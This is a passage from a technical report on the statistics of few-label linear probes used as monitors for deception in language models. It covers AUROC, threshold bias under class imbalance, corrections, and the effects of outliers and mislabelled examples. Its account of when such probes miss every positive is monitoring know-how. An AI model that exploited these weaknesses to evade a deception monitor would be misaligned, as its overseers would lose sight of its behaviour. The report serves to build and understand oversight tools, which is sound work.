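The formula agrees with the limit theorems. If every coordinate has variance 1, then tr(Σ²) = d, and with fixed class sizes the AUROC approaches 1 when Δ/√d grows without bound. Hall, Pittelkow and Ghosh derived the same condition. If Δ is instead a fixed multiple of √d, the AUROC approaches a value between 0.5 and 1.

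### Five examples per class

Suppose d = 4,096, every coordinate has variance 1, Δ = 64 and each class has five training examples. The class means typically differ by 0.125 in each coordinate, an eighth of the standard deviation within a class. The overlap is 64 and the training noise is 4,096 × 0.4 ≈ 1,638, so

AUROC ≈ Φ( 64 / √(2 × 1,702) ) ≈ Φ(1.10) ≈ 0.86

In this example Δ equals √d, the growth rate at which the limit theorems stop guaranteeing success. The AUROC is fairly stable across training sets because the standard deviation of w·μ is only about 5, and roughly two-thirds of such probes have an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.88.

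Almost all of the error comes from training noise, since a probe using the true difference μ as its weight vector would rank practically every pair correctly. The same calculation with other class sizes gives the following figures.

| Examples per class | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Cosine between w and μ | Cosine between two independently trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 5% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
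| 5 | 0.86 | 22% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 43% | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 82% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | over 99% | 0.66 | 0.44 |

With an AUROC of 0.86, a monitor limited to a 1% false-positive rate would miss more than three-quarters of the positives. Increasing the number of examples per class from five to 25 nearly quadruples recall at that false-positive rate, but raises AUROC by only 0.13.

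### What the learned direction means

With five examples per class, the weight vector is about 79 degrees away from the true difference between the classes. The signal contributes 64 of the vector's squared length of about 1,702, or just under 4%, and the rest is noise specific to the ten training examples.

The probe still works because the noise in w points in a random direction, nearly at right angles to μ, and so adds scatter to the scores without favouring either class. The small part of w that lies along μ raises the positives' scores relative to the negatives'. When all variances are 1, the AUROC is Φ(cos θ × √(Δ/2)), where θ is the angle between w and μ, so a large Δ can make up for a small cosine.

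Ranking improves much faster than the direction does. At 25 examples per class, the AUROC is already 0.99 but the cosine is only 0.40. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 would take about 550 per class in this case.

A good AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a probe's weight vector shows how a model represents deception. Interpreting the largest weights would be especially misleading, because most of them would be large by chance. In the example, the training noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.63, and the largest of 4,096 such errors is typically around 2.3, about 18 times the typical true difference.

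If two researchers each train a probe on five independently collected examples per class of the same behaviour, they should expect their weight vectors to have a cosine of about 0.04, give or take 0.016. They might conclude that they had found two unrelated mechanisms, although both probes estimate the same μ. A low cosine between few-label probes is therefore very weak evidence that the underlying concepts differ.

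### From ranking to accuracy

Classification also needs a threshold, which has to be estimated from the same training examples as w. Aoshima and Yata (2017), in *Distance-based classifier by data transformation for high-dimension, strongly spiked eigenvalue models*, describe a version of the mean-difference probe that corrects the threshold's bias using estimates of the trace of each class's covariance from the training data. Measured from the corrected threshold, the average score is Δ/2 for positives and −Δ/2 for negatives, even if the classes differ in size or variance.

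The error rate for a class is then approximately

Φ( −Δ / (2δ) )

where δ is the standard deviation of a new example's score, measured from the threshold. Aoshima and Yata first proved this normal approximation in 2014. They give δ² exactly, and in the worked example it comes to 1,920. The predicted error is Φ(−64/87.6) ≈ 23%, so an AUROC of 0.86 goes with an accuracy of about 77%. Most of the gap between the two figures arises because ranking a pair of examples is easier than classifying a single one. With the best possible threshold for its weight vector, the probe would still get about 22% wrong, so having to estimate the threshold costs only about one percentage point.

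According to the same paper, the error vanishes when μᵀΣμ/Δ² and tr(Σ²)/(n_min Δ²) both go to zero, where n_min is the size of the smaller class and the second ratio is taken for whichever class makes it larger. Up to constants, these ratios also determine the AUROC above, so ranking and classification succeed under the same conditions once the threshold bias is removed.

The normal approximation depends on two assumptions that are not stated in the AUROC derivation. The first is that no single direction holds a substantial share of tr(Σ²), and all six gene-expression data sets that Aoshima and Yata examined appear to break this condition. Their theorem also assumes that the number of examples in each class grows with d, so applying it to five examples is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is safe in the worked example if the noise is Gaussian, because any given probe's scores are then exactly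 normal, but scores from real activations are not guaranteed to be normal.

### The few-shot formula

Neuroscientists arrived at nearly the same calculation by asking how an animal can learn a new visual category from a few examples. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) models this with a single neuron that takes the activity of many others as input. Its weights are the difference between those neurons' average responses to two categories, so it is a mean-difference probe with the threshold at the midpoint.

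They treat each category as a cloud of points shaped like an ellipsoid. Let R₊² = tr(Σ₊) be the squared radius of the positive cloud, D₊ its effective dimension and n the number of training examples in each class. In the notation used here, their error rate for new positives is Φ(−SNR₊), with

SNR₊ = ½ [Δ/R₊² + (R₋²/R₊² − 1)/n] / √[1/(nD₊) + μᵀΣ₋μ/(nR₊⁴) + μᵀΣ₊μ/R₊⁴]

Four properties of the clouds determine the result:

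- Signal is Δ/R₊², the squared distance between the centres relative to the squared radius.
- Bias is R₋²/R₊² − 1. It is negative when the positive cloud is the larger one, and it raises the error on that class.
- Effective dimension is D₊, which reduces the noise in the comparison with the training examples.
- Signal-noise overlap is the variation of each cloud along the line between the centres.

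The numerator is the average score ½(Δ + B) from the fixed-sample limit, divided by R₊². The geometric argument and the few-shot formula therefore agree on the average score, and the formula also includes the scatter around it. The bias and most of the scatter are divided by n, so they shrink as labels are added, but new positives still vary along μ however many labels there are. The mean-difference probe can therefore stop improving while a better linear classifier would go on to separate the classes completely.

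Sorscher and colleagues call the terms in this formula dominant and include several others only in a longer expression, one of which matters a great deal in the worked example. The table breaks down the variance of a new positive example's score, assuming equal covariances and n examples per class.

| Source of variation | Expression | Worked example | Aoshima and Yata | Short formula of Sorscher and colleagues |
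|---|---|---|---|---|
| New example along μ | μᵀΣμ | 64 | Included | Included |
| Noise in the positive training mean | tr(Σ²)/n | 819 | Included | Included |
| Noise in the negative training mean | tr(Σ²)/n | 819 | Included | Omitted |
| Negative training mean along μ | μᵀΣμ/n | 13 | Included | Included |
| Remaining error in the threshold | tr(Σ²)/(n(n−1)) | 205 | Included | Omitted |

The included rows sum to 1,920 for Aoshima and Yata and 896 for the short formula, so the short formula predicts an error of 14% instead of 23%. Kishida's *A geometric theory of few-shot learning* sets out each term of the complete expression, which also accounts for the noise in the negative mean and the scatter of the threshold.

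When the covariances differ, the noise in the negative training mean contributes tr(Σ₊Σ₋)/n, known as noise-noise overlap. Its size depends on whether the two classes vary in the same directions. If two clouds with effective dimension 35 had random orientations in 2,048 coordinates, the term would be only about 2% of the corresponding term for the positive class. If the clouds have the same orientation and shape, the two terms are equal. Photographs of gulls and of pizzas may well vary in different directions. But a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question share a topic, a format and often most of their words, so a researcher predicting a deception probe's error should keep the term.

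### Why a larger effective dimension can help

The effective dimension D = tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²) measures how many directions share the variance, allowing for how evenly they share it. If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, D = k. If one direction holds half the variance and thousands of others share the rest equally, D is only about 4, because squaring makes the largest variance dominate tr(Σ²). Neuroscientists call the same quantity the participation ratio.

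Substituting it into the AUROC formula turns the training noise into

(R⁴/D)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

At a fixed radius, training noise interferes less when D is larger. A probe's score for a new example depends partly on how closely the example's noise aligns with the noise in the training examples, and these noise vectors get closer to perpendicular as D grows.

Changing only the spectrum in the worked example shows the size of this effect. Here d and the total variance both stay at 4,096, Δ stays at 64, each class still has five examples, and μ has a random orientation. With equal variances, D is 4,096 and the AUROC is 0.86. If the i-th largest variance is proportional to 1/√i, D falls to about 1,800 and the AUROC to about 0.77. If that variance is proportional to 1/i, D is about 48 and the AUROC is about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

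This argument requires a fixed radius. Adding pure noise coordinates to an activation also raises D, but it makes the probe worse, as in the earlier simulation where only one coordinate separated the classes. With unit variances, doubling d doubles both D and R², so the training noise R⁴/D also doubles.

The advantage is also specific to small samples. In the worked example, training noise shrinks to the size of the overlap at 128 examples per class, and beyond that D matters less than how the noise is oriented relative to μ. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, found the same pattern in a related theory covering many tasks at once. As the number of examples grew, the separation between signal and noise directions overtook the total signal and the dimension in importance. They derived their formula for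 large training sets, but it also fitted their simulations with small ones.

A network may not be able to raise its effective dimension D without losing signal. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, found a correlation of −0.86 between average signal and average effective dimension across brain regions and the layers of image networks. Layers with a higher dimension tended to have class centres closer together relative to the radius, so choosing a layer for a probe by its effective dimension alone would be a mistake.

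### Tests on image networks

Sorscher and colleagues tested their formula on ResNet50, an image classifier trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories. They chose 1,000 categories that the network had never seen, such as coatis and numbats, and took 500 images of each. They used the activations from the last hidden layer, which has 2,048 coordinates. For each pair of categories, they trained a mean-difference probe on a few images of each and measured its accuracy on other images.

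Average accuracy was 92.0% with one image per category and 98.6% with five. It was only about 50% to 65% on raw pixels or on the activations of a network with random weights. The pixels were also projected down to 2,048 coordinates, so the high accuracy depends on what the network has learned, not on the number of coordinates.

To test the theory, they estimated signal, bias, dimension and overlap for each pair and compared the predicted errors with the measured ones. The points lie close to the predicted curve for pairs ranging from very easy to very hard. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) shows the same agreement with one, two and five training images. Both papers plot the fit but don't report an average prediction error, so it is hard to turn "excellent agreement" into a margin of error for a single probe.

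The formula also explains some cases in which a probe does much better on one category than the other. In one-shot tests on two flowers, the probe recognised 87% of the prairie gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. According to the theory, this happens because the two categories' clouds differ in radius, and the midpoint threshold favours the category with the smaller cloud. Each category had the same number of training images, so unequal class sizes played no part.

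Several other results match the geometry of the fixed-sample limit. With up to about eight images per class, the SVM and the mean-difference probe were roughly equally accurate, and both did better than nearest neighbour. With more images, the SVM did better than the mean-difference probe. The number of examples nearest neighbour needed to beat the mean-difference probe grew exponentially with the dimension. When Sorscher and colleagues kept only the 40 directions with the most variance, this crossover was at about 55 examples per class on their fitted curve.

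Sorscher and colleagues estimated the effective dimension, D, at about 35 for a typical category in the trained network, which is surprisingly low for a theory that relies on high dimension. A probe that used about 200 randomly chosen coordinates performed almost as well as one that used all 2,048, which suggests that the number of coordinates hardly matters once it is much larger than D.

With D = 35, angles between noise vectors vary by about 10 degrees, so the training examples form a fairly rough simplex. The probes succeeded because the signal was strong. If overlap is ignored, Δ must be about a third of R² for the short formula to give 98.6% accuracy with five examples per class, compared with a sixty-fourth of R² in the worked example. Whether a safety probe works with five labels may depend more on how far apart honest and deceptive answers are in the model's activations than on whether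 those activations fit the ideal geometry.

### Tests on brains and language models

Sorscher and colleagues also tested the theory on brain recordings, which are a harder test because neural activity is noisy. They used responses from 168 recording sites in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a region that processes objects. The animals viewed 64 artificial objects, with 50 images of each. Five-shot accuracy averaged 84%, and the predicted errors again matched the measured ones. The effective dimension in these recordings was only about 12.

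St-Yves and colleagues tested the formula independently on brain scans of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They sorted the photographs into 12 broad categories, such as food, sport and vehicles, and selected 580 activity patterns for each. Their version of the formula, which included noise-noise overlap, closely predicted five-shot error for both the measured activity and activity simulated by a neural network they trained to imitate the brain's responses. No category had an effective dimension above 30.

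All these predictions relied on more data than a researcher with five labels would have. Sorscher and colleagues estimated the geometry of each image category from 500 examples, then used it to predict the average error of probes trained on five. Five examples would not have been enough for those estimates, because their sample covariance has rank at most four and a direct estimate of D therefore cannot exceed four, whatever the true value. The experiments show that the right geometric quantities determine few-shot error, but not that a researcher could forecast the error from the few examples alone.

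Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to text by applying it to few-shot classification of concept categories, using activations from various layers of Llama-3-8B. They confirmed that it also applies to text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model that converts a text into a single vector. Some of the geometric properties, and how they changed from layer to layer, were unique to language models. An effective dimension of 35 from an image network is therefore a poor guess for a language model's activations, and a probe's predicted error should be based on measurements from the model and layer it will monitor.

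## What does the theory predict for a few positives and thousands of negatives?

The worked example so far had five training examples in each class, but a researcher building a monitor usually has far more negatives than positives. Suppose the mean-difference probe has five positives and 1,750 negatives, the number of negatives in Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiments. As before, d = 4,096, Δ = 64 and all the variances are 1. The probe now ranks new examples better, but it no longer detects any positives at the midpoint threshold.

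### A modest gain in ranking

The number of negatives enters the AUROC formula only through the training noise, tr(Σ²)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). With five examples per class, each class contributes 4,096/5 ≈ 819. With 1,750 negatives, their share falls to about 2.3, but the positives still contribute 819. Adding the signal-noise overlap of 64 gives

AUROC ≈ Φ( 64 / √(2 × (64 + 819 + 2.3)) ) ≈ Φ(1.52) ≈ 0.94

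The figure for five examples per class was 0.86. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate nearly doubles, from 22% to 43%.

More negatives can remove only the remaining 2.3. A probe trained on five positives and an unlimited supply of negatives ranks new examples exactly as well as one trained on ten of each, because 1/5 + 0 = 1/10 + 1/10. So if the classes start out the same size, adding negatives can never improve the ranking more than doubling both classes would. Most of the gain comes early, since 50 negatives already give an AUROC of 0.93. With 1,750 negatives, adding a sixth positive raises the AUROC to 0.95, a larger improvement than any number of further negatives could give.

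### Why the midpoint threshold misses every positive

The threshold bias is B = tr(Σ₋)/n₋ − tr(Σ₊)/n₊, which is now 2.3 − 819 ≈ −817. Measured from the midpoint threshold, the average scores are

- new positives: ½(64 − 817) ≈ −376
- new negatives: ½(−64 − 817) ≈ −440

The scores in each class have a standard deviation of about 30. The class averages are still 64 apart, so the probe ranks positives above negatives well. But a new positive would have to score 12 standard deviations above its class average to be classified as positive, so the probe calls everything negative. It would still be 99.7% accurate on a test set with the same class proportions, so accuracy alone would not reveal the failure.

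On the training data, the same threshold appears to separate the classes perfectly, with positives scoring +443 on average and negatives −443. New negatives score almost the same as the training negatives, but new positives score 819 less than the training positives. This is because the weight vector contains one-fifth of each training positive's noise, and the dot product of that noise with itself adds about 4,096/5 = 819 to the example's score. New positives don't get this increase. For a training negative, the corresponding effect is only 2.3.

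Hall and colleagues' condition for classifying both classes correctly is Δ > |B|, and here |B| is about 13 times Δ. With 1,750 negatives, it would take 62 positives to bring the average new positive up to the threshold, and the probe would still miss half of new positives. When the signal is this weak, a much smaller imbalance also causes many misses. With five positives and six negatives, B is −137 and the midpoint threshold misses about 81% of new positives, compared with 23% when both classes have five.

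How complete the failure is depends on the effective dimension. Suppose μ has a random orientation and the i-th largest variance is proportional to 1/i, which gives an effective dimension of about 48. B stays at −817 because it depends only on the traces, but the standard deviation of the scores grows from 30 to about 265. The midpoint threshold would then detect roughly one positive in twelve and flag one negative in twenty. A real probe that detects a few positives at its midpoint threshold would therefore not refute the theory.

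### Correcting the threshold

The bias depends on the traces, which a researcher can estimate, and the class sizes, which are already known. Chan and Hall (2009), in *Scale adjustments for classifiers in high-dimensional, low sample size settings*, note that a difference in spread between two classes can hide a difference between their means. For nearest neighbour, their adjustment subtracts from each squared distance half the average squared distance between training examples of the same class. In the fixed-sample limit, the adjusted squared distance from a new positive is tr(Σ₊) to every training positive and tr(Σ₊) + Δ to every training negative, so the difference in spread no longer matters. Chan and Hall add that the SVM and the mean-difference rule need a correction mainly when training samples are small, whereas nearest neighbour benefits more generally. This fits the formulas, in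 which the bias shrinks as 1/n for the SVM and the mean-difference rule but not for nearest neighbour.

For the mean-difference probe, Aoshima and Yata write the correction as two extra terms in the score:

w·(x − (m₊ + m₋)/2) + tr(S₊)/(2n₊) − tr(S₋)/(2n₋)

Here S₊ and S₋ are the sample covariance matrices of the two classes. This rule is equivalent to Chan and Hall's adjusted version. In the worked example, the extra terms add about 408 to every score, which brings the averages to +32 and −32. The corrected threshold misses about 15% of positives and flags about 16% of negatives.

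Five positives are enough to estimate the trace of a 4,096 × 4,096 covariance matrix, though far too few to estimate the whole matrix. With unit variances, the standard deviation of tr(S₊) is about 1% of its value, because the errors in thousands of coordinates average out. The corrected cut-off is half the average dot product between pairs of different positives, minus half the average between pairs of different negatives. It excludes the dot products of examples with themselves, which caused the bias.

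At least two positives are necessary. With a single positive, tr(S₊) is undefined, and the researcher would have to assume that the positives are as noisy as the negatives.

Hall and Pham (2010), in *Optimal properties of centroid-based classifiers for very high-dimensional data*, prove that the adjusted mean-difference rule is optimal, in a sense they define, when two very high-dimensional classes differ mainly in their means. They also report that some methods based on nearest-neighbour distances are not optimal in this sense.

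The table gives the predictions for several class sizes.

| Positives | Negatives | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | New positives above midpoint threshold | New positives above corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.86 | 22% | 77% | 77% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.87 | 24% | 19% | 78% |
| 5 | 50 | 0.93 | 40% | 0% | 84% |
| 5 | 1,750 | 0.94 | 43% | 0% | 85% |
| 10 | 1,750 | 0.98 | 73% | 0% | 92% |

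Throwing away 1,745 negatives would also remove the bias, but it would give up the whole gain in ranking.

A monitor that flags 16% of ordinary conversations is not much use, so a researcher would set the threshold from the scores of held-out negatives instead. This also avoids the bias, and keeping 1,000 of the 1,750 negatives out of training would lower the AUROC by less than 0.001. The trace correction is more useful when negatives are also scarce, or when someone wants to compare a probe's accuracy with the theory.

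### The same bias in other linear methods

The SVM has the same bias in the fixed-sample limit. Nakayama, Yata and Aoshima (2017), in *Support vector machine and its bias correction in high-dimension, low-sample-size settings*, show that the average score of a new example approaches

(±Δ + B) / Δ*, where Δ* = Δ + tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋

with the plus sign for positives. The SVM scales its scores so that training examples on the margin get +1 or −1. The correction estimates B from the sample covariance matrices and Δ* from the squared distance between the training means, then subtracts the ratio B/Δ* from every score.

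One of their simulations resembles a small probe, with five examples in one class, 25 in the other, and up to 4,096 dimensions. At 4,096 dimensions, Δ is 256, much smaller than the difference of 655 between the two noise terms. As the dimension grew, the ordinary SVM's error on the five-example class approached 1, while the corrected SVM performed well on both classes.

Nakayama and colleagues also tested both versions on gene-expression data, averaging over 100 random splits into training and test sets.

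| Data | Genes (d) | Training examples (small and large class) | Estimated \|B\|/Δ | SVM error (small and large class) | Corrected SVM error (small and large class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 7,129 | 5 and 40 | 0.49 | 30% and 0% | 10% and 2% |
| Colon cancer | 2,000 | 5 and 30 | 0.66 | 57% and 8% | 30% and 14% |
| Myeloma | 12,625 | 10 and 100 | 3.03 | 99% and 0.3% | 50% and 19% |

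The myeloma result, which comes from real data, is almost exactly the failure the theory predicts. In the other two data sets |B|/Δ is below 1, so the limit theorem predicts no errors, yet many examples in the small class are already misclassified. Even with the correction, the error on the ten-example class in the myeloma data rose from 37% to 50% as the other class grew from 25 examples to 100. Nakayama and colleagues' proof for growing samples requires the total number of examples to grow more slowly than √d, which is only 64 when d is 4,096. Their SVM formula therefore doesn't cover 1,750 negatives, although the calculation for the mean-difference probe does.

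Distance-weighted discrimination does even worse than the midpoint. With five positives, 1,750 negatives and p = 1, the limiting formula puts its boundary about 95% of the way from the negative training mean to the positive one. Qiao and Zhang (2015), in *Distance-weighted Support Vector Machine*, argue that finding a direction and finding a cut-off are separate tasks, and that distance-weighted discrimination does only the first well. They combine its direction with an SVM's cut-off. In the simplest version, they project the training data onto the direction and fit a one-dimensional SVM to the projections. This makes the cut-off less sensitive to class sizes, but it wouldn't fix the five-positive probe, because the training positives would still have their bonus of 819 and the fitted cut-off would land near the midpoint.

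### What class weights can and cannot do

A common remedy for unequal classes is to multiply each example's loss by a weight, usually inversely proportional to the size of its class. With 1,750 negatives and five positives, the loss on each positive would then get 350 times the weight of the loss on each negative.

If the training data are separable and there is no penalty on the probe's weights, weighting the examples differently has no effect on the final probe. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Giving an example a weight of 350 is the same as including 350 copies of it. The copies all lie at the same point, so they don't move the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, which is where logistic regression trained by gradient descent converges. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting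 in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), logistic regression on artificial separable data ended at the same boundary under every weighting tried.

If training stops early, the resulting classifier can still depend on the importance weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that well-chosen weights can speed up convergence to the maximum-margin boundary.

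A ridge penalty gives class weights some influence, but standard balanced weights don't solve the problem. When the penalty is strong enough to bring the direction close to the mean difference, the offset without class weights approaches log(5/1,750), and the probe classifies everything as negative because negatives are more common. Balanced weights move the cut-off to the midpoint between the two training means, which misses every positive in the worked example. They correct for the unequal number of errors in the loss, but not for the extra noise in the mean of five positives.

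Margin rebalancing deliberately shifts an SVM's threshold by requiring the rare class to clear a margin τ times as wide as the common class's. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) prove that on separable data this moves only the offset and leaves the direction unchanged. Varying τ can place the boundary anywhere between the nearest training examples of the two classes. In their simulations with 100 examples in 200 dimensions, the ordinary SVM's error on the rare class rose towards 1 as that class became rarer, and the best τ made the two classes' errors equal. They suggest a τ of roughly one over the square root of the rare class's share, or about 19 for five examples in 1,755.

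Wang and colleagues change the loss function instead. The logistic loss shrinks exponentially as an example moves away from the boundary, and they replace it with one that shrinks more slowly, as a power of the distance. Class weights then change the final direction even on separable data. In their theory, the weight that works is about the cube of the ratio between the class sizes, which would be 43 million for the worked example. But their classifier has no offset, so it can only correct for the imbalance by changing its direction. A probe with an offset can move its threshold instead.

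### Odd training examples

With only five positives, each one makes up a fifth of the positive mean, so an unrepresentative example could do a lot of harm. Nakayama's 2026 analysis of the SVM summarises each outlier by its effective squared distance from the midpoint between the true class means. This is the squared distance from the midpoint to the outlier's own mean, plus the trace of the outlier's covariance. Nakayama calls it D, but this report uses q to avoid confusion with the effective dimension. An outlier with a small q is hard to keep on the right side of the margin, so the SVM gives it more weight.

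If a class contains m outliers with the same q, they act like a single outlier with effective squared distance q/m. When q/m is less than Δ/4, or equivalently when

m > 4q/Δ

every ordinary example in that class loses its weight in the limit, and the outliers alone represent the class. Nakayama checked this with 20,000 dimensions and q = 2Δ, where the formula gives a critical number of eight. With six outliers, the ten ordinary examples still held about a tenth of their class's weight. With eight they held less than 1%, and with ten they held none.

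In the worked example, an ambiguous conversation might have its mean halfway between the classes and the same noise as any other example. Then q is 4,096 and 4q/Δ is 256, so collapse would take more than 256 such conversations, but the class has only five examples. A single outlier could cause collapse only if it lay within four units of the halfway point, and ordinary examples lie about 64 units away. A stronger signal lowers the number of examples needed but doesn't make collapse likely. If Δ were a third of the squared radius, as it roughly was for the image categories, the critical number would be about 12, which is still more than five.

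Outliers can also shift the threshold, and this takes far fewer of them. Nakayama's formulas imply that with five examples in each class, adding one ambiguous example to one class puts the average new member of the other class on the wrong side of the threshold. Most of that effect comes from the class imbalance, since an ordinary sixth example would also do this. Replacing one of the five with the ambiguous example does much less damage. The clean class's average score moves about 19% closer to the threshold, and the contaminated class's only 1% closer. Outliers in the two classes shift the threshold in opposite directions, and the shifts cancel if the outliers are equally distant and the classes have the same size and noise.

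### Wrong labels

Nakayama's theorem doesn't cover wrong labels. It assumes that the line from the halfway point between the class means to the outlier's mean is nearly at right angles to the difference between the class means, in the sense that the dot product of the two vectors becomes negligible compared with Δ*. But when a negative is mislabelled as a positive, that line runs directly along the difference, towards the wrong class, and the dot product has size Δ/2.

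The assumption therefore holds for a flipped label only if Δ/Δ* goes to zero, which means that the distance between the classes is tiny compared with the noise in the training means. It fails in Hall and colleagues' setting, where Δ grows in proportion to d. In the worked example with five examples per class, the neglected term is Δ/2 divided by Δ*, or 32/1,702 ≈ 0.02. This is half the size of the average scores that the theorem is meant to predict, which are only ±Δ/Δ* ≈ ±0.04.

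For the mean-difference probe, the effect of flipped labels is easy to calculate directly. If a fraction f of the positives are really negatives, the positive training mean moves that fraction of the way towards the negative class. The average gap between the scores of new positives and new negatives shrinks from Δ to (1 − f)Δ, while the training noise stays the same. With plentiful negatives, the probe then ranks about as well as one trained on

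n₊(1 − f)²

correctly labelled positives. One wrong label among five leaves the equivalent of 3.2 good positives, and the AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.89. Removing the doubtful example would leave four good positives and an AUROC of 0.91. With two wrong labels the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.88 if the researcher removes both. A transcript that might not be deception at all can therefore be worse than no transcript.

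Wrong labels among the negatives affect the direction much less. If 1% of the 1,750 conversations labelled ordinary contain the behaviour, the gap between the classes shrinks by only 1%. These errors affect the threshold more, because hidden positives tend to have high scores. If 1% of the held-out negatives are really positives, a threshold that flags 1% of the held-out set flags only about 0.64% of true negatives, and recall falls from 43% to 37%. Reading the highest-scoring held-out negatives before setting the threshold would catch many of these errors and might also reveal a sixth positive.

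## What changes when there are hundreds or thousands of labels?

In the fixed-sample limit, the noise vectors of different examples are exactly perpendicular. Real noise vectors are only approximately perpendicular, and the discrepancies add up as the training set grows. Hall and colleagues let the number of examples n grow with the dimension d, but only if d/n² still goes to infinity. For Llama-3.3-70B, with d = 8,192, n² equals d at about 90 labels, so the simplex is a reliable approximation only with far fewer labels.

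To see where the square comes from, suppose all directions have equal variance. The cosine between two noise vectors is then typically about 1/√d. Each example has n − 1 such cosines with the others, and in the worst case their effects all add instead of cancelling, for a total of roughly n/√d. At d = 8,192, that total is 0.11 with ten labels and 1.1 with a hundred. The worst case is pessimistic, so nothing changes suddenly when the total passes 1 at the 91st label. But if the variances are unequal, the effective dimension replaces d, and with an effective dimension of 48 the total reaches 1 at only seven labels.

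With more labels than this, the proportional limit is the natural tool.

### What the proportional limit keeps track of

In this limit n/d stays fixed, so the extra labels make up for the extra coordinates and Δ can stay constant. For the mean-difference probe with unit variances and equal class sizes, the training noise tr(Σ²)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋) is 4d/n. This depends only on n/d, so the earlier AUROC formula still applies. Logistic regression and the SVM need new theory because their weights have no explicit formula.

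Gao and colleagues study ridge logistic regression with a teacher–student model. The "teacher" is a hidden weight vector that generates the labels. An activation with teacher score u is positive with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u)), so labels are nearly random close to the boundary and nearly certain far from it. The "student" is the probe, which sees only the activations and labels. The analysis has four steps:

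1. Split the probe's weight vector into a part along the teacher's direction, with length a, and a part at right angles to it, with length s.
2. Treat the perpendicular part as pure noise. The activations are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, so only the length of this part matters.
3. Let n and d grow. A result called the convex Gaussian min-max theorem replaces the whole random data matrix with two random vectors, which reduces a search over thousands of weights to three equations. Their solution gives a and s for any n/d, penalty λ and signal strength.
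4. Compute the accuracy, which depends on the weights only through a/s. At a/s = 0 the probe guesses. As a/s grows, it approaches the accuracy of the teacher itself.

The cosine between the probe and the true direction is a/√(a² + s²). The expected cosine between two probes trained on independent data is its square, a²/(a² + s²). The cosines in the earlier mean-difference table have the same relationship.

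### How the penalty trades noise against bias

Mai and Liao (2019), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, use a model closer to the one in earlier sections, with two equally common Gaussian classes that share a covariance Σ. They prove that when n and d are large, the fitted weights behave like

w ≈ (λI + θΣ)⁻¹(ημ + noise)

where I is the identity matrix, and the numbers θ and η depend on the data, the loss and λ. With no penalty, the average direction is Σ⁻¹μ, the ideal direction that LDA tries to estimate. With a huge penalty, Σ hardly matters and the average direction is μ, as for the mean-difference probe. In between, the probe gives less weight to directions whose variance is well above λ/θ and leaves the others almost alone.

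The size of the noise relative to the signal also depends on λ, and falls towards √(d/n) as λ goes to infinity. A stronger penalty therefore gives a less noisy weight vector, but one that makes less use of the covariance. The best λ is usually an intermediate value. In simulations with d = 300 and n = 900, the predicted error curves matched the measured ones almost exactly.

If all directions have the same variance, ignoring the covariance does not increase the error, and an infinite penalty is best. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) agrees for balanced classes, finding that the error approaches the lowest possible value as the penalty λ grows. With unbalanced classes the best penalty is finite, and *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) recovers both results as its heavy-tailed data approach the Gaussian case. The threshold probably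 explains part of the difference between balanced and unbalanced classes. A very strong penalty shrinks the weights until the offset mostly determines the prediction, and the probe then assigns everything to the larger class.

In the teacher–student model, by contrast, Gao and colleagues find that accuracy can rise and then fall as the penalty λ increases, even though all directions have equal variance. Their data form a single cloud with a boundary through it, and the examples near the boundary contain information about its position that a plain average cannot fully use. So the case for an infinite penalty depends on the classes forming two separate clouds.

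*Large dimensional analysis of general margin based classification methods* (Huang, 2019) extends the comparison to the SVM and distance-weighted discrimination. With a large enough penalty λ, these methods and logistic regression all become the mean-difference probe, because every score is then close to zero and every example affects the weights equally. Huang models noise that has the same variance in every direction except a few, where it is higher. If these high-variance directions are all parallel or perpendicular to μ, accuracy keeps rising with λ. If one of them is at any other angle to μ, accuracy peaks at a finite λ, and the SVM's peak is slightly lower than the others'. The SVM is also the most sensitive to a penalty that is too weak when there are fewer labels than coordinates.

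Huang's formulas come from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but they agreed well with simulations at d = 250. The results were less clear on breast cancer data from 235 patients and 169 genes. The theory predicted a best accuracy of 83.6% for the SVM and 83.8% for both logistic regression and distance-weighted discrimination. Cross-validation gave 84.4%, 81.6% and 80.7% respectively. The predictions were within about three percentage points, but they ranked the SVM last when it had the highest cross-validated accuracy.

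Mai and Liao also find that, in their model, the squared loss, which is equivalent to ridge LDA, gives the lowest error of any smooth convex loss once λ is well chosen. They note that other researchers found it slightly worse than the best loss when the labels come from a logistic model. The choice between ridge LDA and ridge logistic regression therefore depends on which model better describes activations, and the theory gives no strong reason to expect a large difference in error.

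### When the training classes stop being separable

With enough labels, a probe can no longer separate its training classes, and in the proportional limit this change happens abruptly at a threshold. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) calculates the threshold for Gaussian data labelled by a logistic teacher. Unpenalised logistic regression has a finite solution only with more labels than this threshold.

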